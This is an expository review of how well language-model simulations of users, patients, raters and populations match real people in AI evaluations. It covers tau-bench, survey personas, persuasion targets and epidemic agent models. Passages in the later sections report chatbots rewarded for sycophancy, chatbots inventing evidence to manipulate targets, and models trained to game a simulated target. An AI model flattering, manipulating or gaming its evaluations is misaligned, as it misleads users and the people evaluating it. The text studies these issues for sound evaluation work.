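The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. Its average with simulated customers over the six levels is 50% by design, so the simulation overestimated its success by about five points on average. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average but not in the calibration error. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

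Some of the 15.1 points may be noise, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. If the agent completes a task 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. People would then seem to do surprisingly well on that task, but so would simulated customers if the researchers ran it again.

This problem can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

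| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success rate between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups is too large to be. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

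The study can't show that dialect caused the gap. Everyone in the first American group was white and everyone in the second was Black. Participants also reported their own dialect, so the researchers don't know how much of it appeared in what they typed. Whatever the cause, a company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would get a single success rate and not learn that the agent served one group much worse than another.

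The researchers tried to make the simulated customers more representative. Telling them to be less polite reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving them a typical name and a home city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6 points. A developer can't tell in advance which of these changes will help.

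### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tau-bench tasks with 451 people in the US and with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was with people. The four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters made it look worse, probably because these models struggled to follow the task instructions.

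The scores are higher partly because simulated customers are easier to help. In one task, a man wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asks for his name, ZIP code and order number, a human participant types only the name and ZIP code, and later says he is not sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same man, replies in full sentences, says it doesn't remember the order number and confirms exactly what it wants. It finishes in three turns, and the human takes eight.

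Across all the conversations, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49.0%. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or to repeat a blunt correction, while GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach (19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's). These last figures are rough because the researchers searched for particular words and did not check that each message followed a mistake by the agent.

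When simulating customers, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent more favourably than people did on most questions about the experience. The largest gap was on whether the agent seemed human-like, where GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the length of the scale. But its answers were slightly less likely than people's to indicate that the agent had completed the task.

People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. So the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is a difference in how often the database ended up in the right state, which is not quite the same as how often customers got what they wanted.

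Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100, which averages four scores for behaviour, one for agreement on ratings, and one for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with real people. When they compared groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

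The parts of the index are more informative than the total, because a simulator that behaves more like a customer may give a less accurate success rate. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and a calibration error of 17.2 points, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of only 8.6 points, even though it behaved so differently from people that its index was 61.9. Even two groups of people had a calibration error of 8.1 points, so a simulator should not be expected to reach zero.

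Prompting for realism can have the same effect. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it also became more uncertain than people, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

### From customer service to safety

These numbers don't directly measure the safety of a chatbot, because an agent that fails at a task such as exchanging a keyboard has usually harmed nobody. But simulated users may behave similarly in safety evaluations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares simulated users with people in 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 domains, including general health, mental health and nutrition. The people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Models prompted to play users wrote between 309 and 2,102, disclosed more about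 themselves and gave much more positive feedback. Simulated users thus seem unusually easy to talk to in many settings, not only in customer service.

Easy simulated users make the agent look better in tau-bench, but in a safety test they could make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous. Simulated patients who describe all their symptoms will probably get better advice than real patients, which makes the chatbot look safer. Simulated patients who accept a refusal probably also make it look safer, because they never find out whether it would give in. But simulated patients who do as they are told will follow bad advice more often than real patients, which makes the chatbot look more dangerous.

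Suppose the chatbot gives bad advice to 4% of simulated patients, and half of those act on it and come to harm. The simulated rate of harm is 2%. Suppose also that real patients leave out symptoms, so 12% of them get bad advice. The true rate of harm is then 1.2% if one in ten of those patients comes to harm, and 4% if one in three does, so the simulation could have overestimated or underestimated it. Knowing that simulated users are too cooperative is therefore not enough to determine the direction of the error, let alone correct it.

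Evaluators can partly check a safety test against people. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to count how often chatbots behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have feelings or a body. Such behaviour may lead people to trust a chatbot too much or become attached to it. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that behaved this way either often or rarely, and people perceived the one that did so often as more human-like. This supports the assumption that the behaviours they count affect real users. It doesn't show that simulated users can detect small differences between chatbots, because the researchers tested only the two extremes with people.

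### Evidence in favour of simulators

The best case for simulators comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine models while working on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, and rated the assistant after each conversation. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users and a separate GPT-4o rater score the assistants.

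They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, to compare the two sets of ratings over 27 groups. Each group was one assistant at one of three levels of difficulty or with one of three types of document. With a simple prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user being simulated, with details such as message length and how the user gives feedback, raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than 5 dollars for a human one.

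These are good results, but they make the simulator look somewhat better than it is. The researchers took each profile from the conversation that the simulator was trying to match, which a developer without human conversations can't do. Predicting that hard problems will get lower ratings also raises the correlation, but it doesn't help anyone choose between assistants. In the document task, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two small Phi-3 models, so recognising those two may account for much of the agreement.

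Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. For conversations about documents, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. The simulation clearly identifies the bad assistant, but the order of the other 17 may mean very little.

When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time, so a small human study can also get a ranking wrong. The alternative to simulated users is often to test with no users at all. In the medical study, Command R+ was the worst of the three chatbots at naming conditions when it worked alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance, but exam questions didn't predict people's results either. In several scenarios, chatbots scored above 80% on related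 questions from medical licensing exams, while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded.

Despite their criticisms, Zhou and colleagues think simulators are valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many models. A developer who changes an agent every day can't recruit 451 people each time. Running the same simulated customers before and after a change is a reasonable way to notice if the change has broken something.

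### Rankings and rates

Success rates measured with simulated users usually differed from those measured with real users. Simulated patients did much better than people, and most simulated customers overstated the agent's success rate. A few simulators came close to the human success rates on tau-bench, but the researchers needed the human results to identify them, because neither general ability nor resemblance to people predicted which simulators would be accurate.

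Rankings have more support, but not from the studies of patients and customers. Testing a ranking requires giving several systems to both people and simulated users, and in each of the tau-bench studies people used only one agent. The evidence comes from SimulatorArena and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In *PRISM-X*, simulated versions of 530 people put four models in the same overall order as the people themselves. Both studies measured how much users liked an assistant, not whether it harmed them. For now, it seems reasonable to trust a simulated ranking when the systems differ a lot and the difference has little to do with the ways simulated users are unrealistic.

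The second condition matters for the medical chatbot. Suppose one version gives advice immediately and another asks several questions first. Simulated patients who volunteer every symptom gain nothing from the questions, so the two versions would do equally well, or the first might do better because it is quicker. But more than half of Bean's sampled participants began by giving incomplete information. With patients like these, the second version could be much safer, so relying on the simulation could mean choosing the wrong one.

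Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. For the medical chatbot, that set should include cases where people tend to leave out something important, such as how suddenly a headache began.

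## Experiments comparing simulated judgements with human judgements

Some evaluations need only a judgement from the simulated person, such as an answer to a survey question, a rating of how harmful a reply is, or a report that an argument has changed their mind. This should be easier to simulate than a conversation, because it doesn't involve choosing which symptoms to mention or when to stop asking questions. Two studies from 2024 made this approach look very promising.

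### Survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is the best-known result, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats it.

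Comparing the simulations with people's own consistency is fair, because no simulation can be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But many survey questions have one popular answer, so someone who knew nothing about the participants could often guess right. A revised version of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, reports how accurate such guesses are.

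| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| random guess | 35% | 44% |
| the most popular answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| persona with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| persona with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| persona with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| the same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

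A score of 87% is less impressive when guessing the most popular answer gets 75%. Interviews close half of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers close two-thirds of it. Demographic facts such as age, gender and race add almost nothing. Personas built from those facts agreed with the actual person 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with the answers the model gave without any information about the person. The developer's simulated patients, with an age and a diagnosis, are more like these demographic personas than the ones built from two-hour interviews.

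The interviews help because the transcript sometimes contains the answer and sometimes lets the model infer it. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Neither interviews nor survey answers helped much in predicting how participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, personas given both had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The personas also chose the most profitable option more often than people did. A rich profile therefore improved predictions of what people think, but not of what they do when something is at stake. Deciding whether to stop taking a medicine also has consequences, so accurate predictions of survey answers are weak evidence that personas can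 predict that decision.

The simulated people were also too similar to each other. The answers of personas given only demographic facts varied 70% as much as real people's, and the answers of those given interviews and survey answers varied 87% as much. The personas' opinions followed their politics too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for the demographic personas and 0.38 for those given the most information. An evaluator looking for patients who react unusually to an answer may find too few of them in such a sample.

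### Effects in experiments

In the other 2024 study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether simulated people respond to changes as real people do. They collected 70 survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers, and had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in each one. Across 476 effects, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

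The later journal version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, found that the correlation remained high for experiments published after the model's training data ended, so it can't be mainly due to recall from that data.

But a correlation doesn't measure scale. If every simulated effect were three times as large as the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The journal version found that the simulations systematically overestimated effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran with their participants, the richest personas achieved a correlation of 0.92 but overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Demographic personas overstated them by a factor of 8.2. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who planned a human experiment from an effect overstated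 4.9 times would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

The correlation also depends on how different the effects are. Ranking five carefully written warnings is harder than predicting that a moving story will have more effect than a change of font. The journal version includes 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once and so are closer to a developer's choice between safeguards. The correlations were lower in these studies, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. The simulation may be just as good as asking a few colleagues which warning they like.

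### False alarms

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The simulated participants reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But where the original study had found no significant effect, they produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

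So the simulations found an effect about as often when people had shown none as when people had shown one. Suppose that a share π of possible safeguards really work. Let s be the chance that the simulation shows a significant effect for a safeguard that works, and f the chance that it shows one for a safeguard that doesn't. If a safeguard has a significant effect in the simulation, the chance that it really works is

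πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.2, s = 0.8 and f = 0.75, this is 21%. The developer already knew that 20% of safeguards work, so they have learned almost nothing from the simulation. In a human experiment with the same π and s and the conventional false-alarm rate of 5%, this would be 80%.

Testing a simulation only against known effects measures how often it reproduces real effects (s), but not how often it finds effects that don't exist (f). A simulator that found a significant effect in every experiment would get a perfect score on such a test. This mistake is easy to make because journals prefer to publish positive findings, which leaves researchers fewer null results to test a simulation on.

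The true false-alarm rate may be lower than Cui's figures suggest. People's answers are noisier than the simulated data, as Cui and colleagues point out, so some of the original studies may have missed a real effect. But noise can't explain every false alarm. In one experiment by Park and colleagues, the effect on people was close to zero, yet personas built from demographic facts showed a significant effect in one direction and personas built from survey answers showed one in the other. At least one of these results must be wrong. Personas built from interviews showed no significant effect, which matches the result for people.

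Simulations are also worse at reproducing interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a warning might help most patients but make anxious ones stop their treatment, which could matter more than the average effect. Cui's simulations reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers media research, personas reproduced 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions. Interactions often fail to replicate in people too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

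A developer can measure false alarms by testing simulated people on changes that real people are known to ignore, such as two versions of a warning that had the same effect on real patients. If the simulated patients respond differently to the two versions, their response to a new warning is weak evidence of how real patients would respond. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, recommends collecting at least some human responses to the question under study. Researchers can also use these responses to correct the simulated ones.

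### Safety ratings and disagreement

Developers also use simulated raters to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. People often disagree about this, and their disagreement can be informative. Suppose raters score two answers from 1 (safe) to 3 (harmful). Everyone gives the first answer a 2. Half the raters give the second a 1, and the other half give it a 3, perhaps because they read "go easy on the tablets" as advice to skip doses. Both answers average 2, so the average doesn't show the problem with the second.

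Raters sometimes disagree out of carelessness, but sometimes because of who they are. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* that younger people may find a comment toxic that older people consider harmless. In one of their five datasets, 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24.

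Xu and colleagues asked four language models to adopt a rater's demographic persona, give a short reason and then rate the text. The table shows the average difference between the most accurate model's ratings and the human rater's. All the scales run from 1 to 5 except safety, which runs from 1 to 3.

| What people rated | Error of the best persona model | Error of predicting the average rating |
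|---|---|---|
| safety of chatbot conversations | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| offensiveness of comments | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| toxicity of comments | 0.927 | 1.045 |
| politeness of emails | 0.933 | 0.846 |
| how doctors communicate with patients | 0.989 | 0.873 |

No model did better on politeness or doctors' communication than a program that gives every text the same average rating. The result on doctors' communication is a bad sign for a developer who wants simulated patients to rate a medical chatbot.

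The safety result looks much better, but predicting the average is a weak baseline on a three-point scale. If 70% of ratings were 1 and 30% were 3, predicting the average of 1.6 would miss by 0.84 on average, whereas always predicting 1 would miss by 0.6. The table also doesn't show whether the personas helped, because it has no results for the same models without them. When Xu and colleagues added simulated ratings to another model's training data, ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas selected to represent different viewpoints. This suggests the demographic details may not have contributed much.

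Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that three models without personas showed no consistent bias toward any group, including the majority, when judging toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. For example, the models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness but less on one of the toxicity datasets. Any differences were small, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55.

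Brown and colleagues conclude that persona prompts could bring only small gains, which are probably not worth the risk of stereotyping. They did not test any personas, but their inference is reasonable. If a model already agrees about equally with men and women, telling it to be a woman can't close much of a gap.

A model can agree equally with every group and still fail to reproduce the disagreement among raters. If raters split evenly over whether an answer is harmful, a model that returns one label must contradict half of them, even if it contradicts equal numbers of men and women. Brown and colleagues found that disagreement among people was by far the best predictor of where models and people would disagree. A developer can therefore use a model to rate the clear cases and should spend the money for human raters on the contentious ones. To find those, the developer needs several people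 to rate at least a sample of the answers, because a single confident label from a model doesn't show whether people are divided.

### Preferences between models

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which and then rank them. They also gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI behaviour, and asked it to rank the chatbots under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o read that person's four conversations before ranking. In the second, it received only the topic and held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking.

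To compare two rankings of four chatbots, the researchers looked at the six possible pairs:

τ = (C − D) / 6

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. As a benchmark for consistency, the researchers also had participants rate each chatbot from 0 to 100 and checked how well each person's ratings matched their own ranking.

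| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| the person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| chance | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.11 means the simulated person put about 56% of pairs in the same order as the real one, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Yet when the researchers combined all the rankings into an overall strength for each chatbot, the simulated and human strengths correlated at 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second.

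Both results can be true because individual errors cancel out. With over 1,800 sets of rankings, a slight tendency in the right direction is enough to produce the right overall order. But four chatbots are very few for a correlation, and people clearly preferred two of them to the other two. In the first condition, the simulation also reversed the top two, which people had ranked close together.

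The cancelling also depended on the researchers having randomised the order of the chatbots. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. Because the order was random, GPT-4o's bias affected every chatbot equally. A developer who always listed the new version first would probably have concluded that it was better whether or not it was.

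GPT-4o probably agreed less with people in the second condition because it was judging different conversations. People raised abortion, immigration and recent news, while the simulated users mostly raised safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income. The chatbots also responded differently to simulated users. When a human user became more sycophantic, so did the chatbot on its next turn, and vice versa. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became slightly less so. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot and a user gradually talk each other into something could therefore miss it with simulated users like these.

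GPT-4o did share one human bias, a tendency to prefer sycophantic chatbots, which was about as strong in its simulated users as in people. This makes GPT-4o a more accurate stand-in for people's preferences, but a chatbot would rank higher for flattery in both sets of rankings. Agreement between simulated and human preferences is therefore no evidence that the preferred chatbot is safe.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt. Newer simulators might do better for individuals.

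### Changes of belief

Some safety evaluations test whether an AI system can manipulate people's beliefs. Deliberately misleading real people is hard to justify, so evaluators often have the system argue with a simulated target and record the target's stated belief before and after.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-5 argue with real people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". The participants reported their belief after each message. About half of them barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually moved part of the way back.

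The researchers then built three simulated targets. The first was a language model with ordinary instructions. The second was also given a description of how beliefs on the topic are connected, for example that someone who thinks short videos harm attention is more likely to think social media makes people stupid. The third used a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and updates connected beliefs together. A language model split the persuader's message into claims, the network updated its probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply that matched them.

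Six persuaders argued with each target. Five were leading language models, and the sixth only repeated in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. Repetition ranked second with the ordinary target, first with the target that had the description, and last with the Bayesian target. On one claim, repetition moved the ordinary target by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point.

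Repeating a sentence seems very unlikely to persuade people better than five leading models do. But the human participants faced only GPT-5, so there is no human ranking to show which of the three orders is closest to the truth. The Bayesian target's resistance to repetition is also partly built in, because the force of a message depends on how much logic, emotion or authority it contains.

Moore and colleagues also measured how closely each target reproduced real people's beliefs about one claim. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for each of the others. Predicting one person's beliefs from those of another who started from a similar position gave an error of 0.151. So a target that ranks bare repetition first and one that ranks it last fit the human data almost equally well, just as opposite rules for choosing a field fit the history of the Anasazi valley. An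 evaluator can't choose between such targets by their fit to people's beliefs alone, at least not with this much data.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how models respond to individual arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same person, one that had changed the person's mind and one that had not. They asked eight models to play the person who wrote the post and decide whether each reply had changed their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

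This is a hard test because the models knew nothing about the person beyond the post, and a human stranger might not do much better. People may also change their minds without saying so. But the models' errors were partly systematic. By design, half of the replies had succeeded, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of them and GLM-4.7 about 33%. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the person, its figure fell to about 20%. An evaluator using the same model and the same arguments can therefore find a persuader very powerful or nearly harmless, depending on how they word the request.

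People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. A panel of several models would probably not help much, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

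### What simulated targets can show about manipulation

A simulated target can show that a chatbot will attempt manipulation, for example by inventing a medical study. But simulated targets are poor measures of how much a chatbot can influence people, and so far they don't reliably show which of two chatbots is more manipulative. Suppose one version of the medical chatbot cites invented statistics and another plays on patients' fear of side effects. If simulated patients give emotional appeals too little weight, as Chen's results suggest, the second version could look safer even if it influences more real patients. The problem gets worse if a developer trains a model to score well against a simulated target, because the model may learn whatever influences the target, whether or not it works on people.

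Two checks can reveal a bad target without new human data. One is to include a persuader that only repeats the claim. The other is to argue both for and against the same claim from equally distant starting points. When Moore and colleagues ran the second check on the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, the target with the description moved 92 points when the persuader argued for the claim and not at all when it argued against. Failing either check is a good reason not to use a target, though passing both wouldn't show that it responds as people do.

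To check a ranking, the developer needs to test more than one persuader on people. This is feasible for ordinary claims, because the conversations in Moore's main experiment took at most ten minutes, and 32 participants were enough to distinguish GPT-5's effect from that of an unrelated chat. Distinguishing two good persuaders would take many more participants. If the persuaders rank in the same order with the simulated target as with people, the developer has some reason to use the target for claims too dangerous to test on people, such as that insulin is unnecessary. That still assumes that the persuader that is best at changing minds about social media is also best at changing them about insulin.

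## Simulated populations and experiments run inside them

Some effects of an AI system appear only when people influence each other. Suppose the medical chatbot wrongly tells a few hundred patients that a common blood-pressure tablet is dangerous. They mention it to friends, some of the friends repeat it, and people who have never used the chatbot stop taking the tablet. The developer wants to know whether having the chatbot send out a correction a day later would stop the rumour. The developer can't find this out from separate conversations, however many it runs, and needs a simulated population. Epstein's standard applies most directly to this use of personas.

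### Who the agents represent

Researchers have used simulated populations to test news-feed algorithms, which can affect a whole society. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes studies, including one with 500 agents, in which social-media users created from survey answers interact under different feeds. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that a few highly connected people or a rare subgroup can determine what happens in a real network, so a small sample may behave differently from the full population.

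*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) simulates the effects of AI policies and has a language model rate the resulting scenarios as members of the public would. The target pattern is the public's ratings. The researchers validated the model on 234 scenarios, each rated by six or seven people, and found that it did not match any demographic group significantly better than another. This is evidence about the ratings, not about whether the scenarios would happen.

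In other simulations, the agents represent AI systems. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in a virtual world where phishing messages and hidden malicious instructions seemed to spread between agents through shared messages and memories. Agents that cooperated with others run by the same model could also start to behave differently when mixed with agents run by other models. These agents are the systems under test, so they don't have to resemble people. The agents in the developer's simulation do need to resemble people, because the rumour spreads among patients.

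### A simulated epidemic

Several teams have closely examined simulated populations that model an epidemic. Like the rumour, an epidemic spreads from person to person and leads people to change their behaviour.

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulate a virus spreading through a fictional town of 100 agents, two of them infected at the start. Every day, ChatGPT receives each agent's age, personality, job and symptoms, along with the share of the town that caught the virus the day before, and decides whether the agent stays at home. Agents who go out meet five others, and each contact between an infected and a susceptible agent has a 10% chance of passing on the virus. Agents who feel ill tend to stay at home, and more of the others do so as cases rise. The town goes through several waves of infection, as many real places have.

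The simulation grew the waves, so it is a candidate explanation of them, but *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a much simpler one. The paper fits an equation to 462 decisions collected from another language model, DeepSeek. The equation uses an agent's symptoms, the infection rate and the square of the infection rate to predict whether the agent stays at home. The paper then adds this equation to a standard epidemiological model, which tracks only how many people are in each stage of the disease. The combined model also produced a flattened peak and, when the virus was not too contagious, several waves. Because a model without agents can produce the waves, they are no evidence that the agents' personalities or reasoning are realistic. Janssen found much the same about the Anasazi model.

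A more demanding check compares agents with people in the same situation. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) does this with data from an epidemic game that people played at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad. Agents run by four models quarantined most on day six of 15, at rates of 58% to 65%. The check is more demanding because data from such a game can show that a simulation has the wrong quarantine rate on a particular day, whereas many different populations could produce several waves. In the study, telling agents where they lived did not by itself produce cultural differences in their behaviour.

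### From individuals to groups and back

Suppose 100 people hear the rumour about the tablet. One repeats it at once, another repeats it after one person has, another after two people have, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up repeating it. Now suppose a simulation gets 99 of these people exactly right but makes the person who should wait for one other wait for two. The first person repeats the rumour and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that nearly identical crowds can behave very differently for this reason. An evaluator who checked the agents one by one would find them almost perfect, yet the simulation would predict that one person repeats the rumour instead of 100.

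The reverse inference also fails, because the group pattern can be right when the individuals are wrong, as with the rival rules for the Anasazi. Taillandier and colleagues call the first problem the "micro-to-macro validity gap", in which flaws in a language model carry over to the agents, spread through their interactions, and produce a group pattern that looks plausible but isn't valid.

Interaction can also hide errors by making agents more alike. Because language-model agents are often too agreeable, a simulated town may drift towards a polite consensus that real residents would never reach. The consensus is stable, and repeating the simulation won't expose it. Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring the drift with an index:

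H(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀)

Here Var(Xₜ) is the variance of the agents' opinions at step t. The index is 0 if opinions are as varied as at the start and 1 if everyone agrees. People also influence each other, so a high value isn't necessarily a mistake. To judge it, an evaluator needs to know how much real groups converge.

They also suggest replacing the language-model agents with simple ones that make the same choices at the same overall rates but ignore each other. If the group pattern stays the same, the conversations between agents did not cause it. A second test replaces the agents with a minimal rule fitted to the same data, which is close to what *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* did with the epidemic.

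Even good agents can produce a wrong result if their environment is wrong. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* criticises simulations in which everyone learns information as soon as it exists. In the epidemic model, every agent learns the exact infection rate every day. If the developer's simulation likewise shows the correction to every agent, it will probably make the safeguard look more effective than it is, even if each agent responds just as a person would. The paper recommends specifying separately who sees what, who can act when, and how actions change the environment, then varying one at a time.

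### Minimum standards for exploration

Taillandier and colleagues think simulated populations of this kind can't yet support precise forecasts but can be useful for exploring hypotheses if they meet four criteria. The general pattern must persist when researchers repeat the simulation with different random numbers, rephrase the prompts, or switch to a different family of models. The simulation must also produce a claim that researchers can test on people.

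Work at Virginia Tech shows how well the epidemic model meets two of these criteria. When Williams and Hosseinichimeh wrote that an agent "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it, the results did not change significantly. When they used "learns about" instead, the share of agents going out fell by about 10 percentage points at the same infection rate. They had expected a fall, because someone who has just heard of a virus may be more cautious. The agents may therefore have responded sensibly, but a modeller could easily choose between "knows" and "learns" without realising that the choice affects the epidemic. The experiment covered one pair of synonyms, with five runs per version, on a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

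*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a dissertation from the same university, compares 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of them, an agent's traits affected its decisions in the same direction, but the size of the effects differed several-fold. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how its agents would behave as a group. The dissertation concludes that such simulations are best for qualitative claims and weakest for quantitative ones. Even agreement on direction is limited evidence, because the models may make the same mistakes.

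Asking a model what it knows about people cannot replace these tests. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found that a model can correctly identify a known relationship in epidemiology while the agents it runs fail to reproduce it. The paper suggests choosing a model by how well its agents reproduce the relationships that matter most for the planned simulation. For the rumour, these relationships might include how much more readily people believe a friend than a stranger.

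### When the treatment changes the person

Williams and Hosseinichimeh also tested whether agents would stay at home more if they didn't need the money. They changed the prompt so that the agent, instead of going to work to support itself, goes to work even though it already has enough savings. At the same infection rate, the share of agents going out rose by about 9 percentage points.

Williams and Hosseinichimeh suggest that this result may have arisen because the model portrayed someone who goes to work without needing the money as enjoying it. The researchers meant to change the agent's finances, but they may have changed its character too. Someone who took the result literally might advise a government not to give workers money during an epidemic.

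Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this can happen in any simulated experiment. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The profile doesn't specify how fit he is, so the simulator infers it from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises with the general coach, so the two conversations may end up involving different people even though they began with the same profile.

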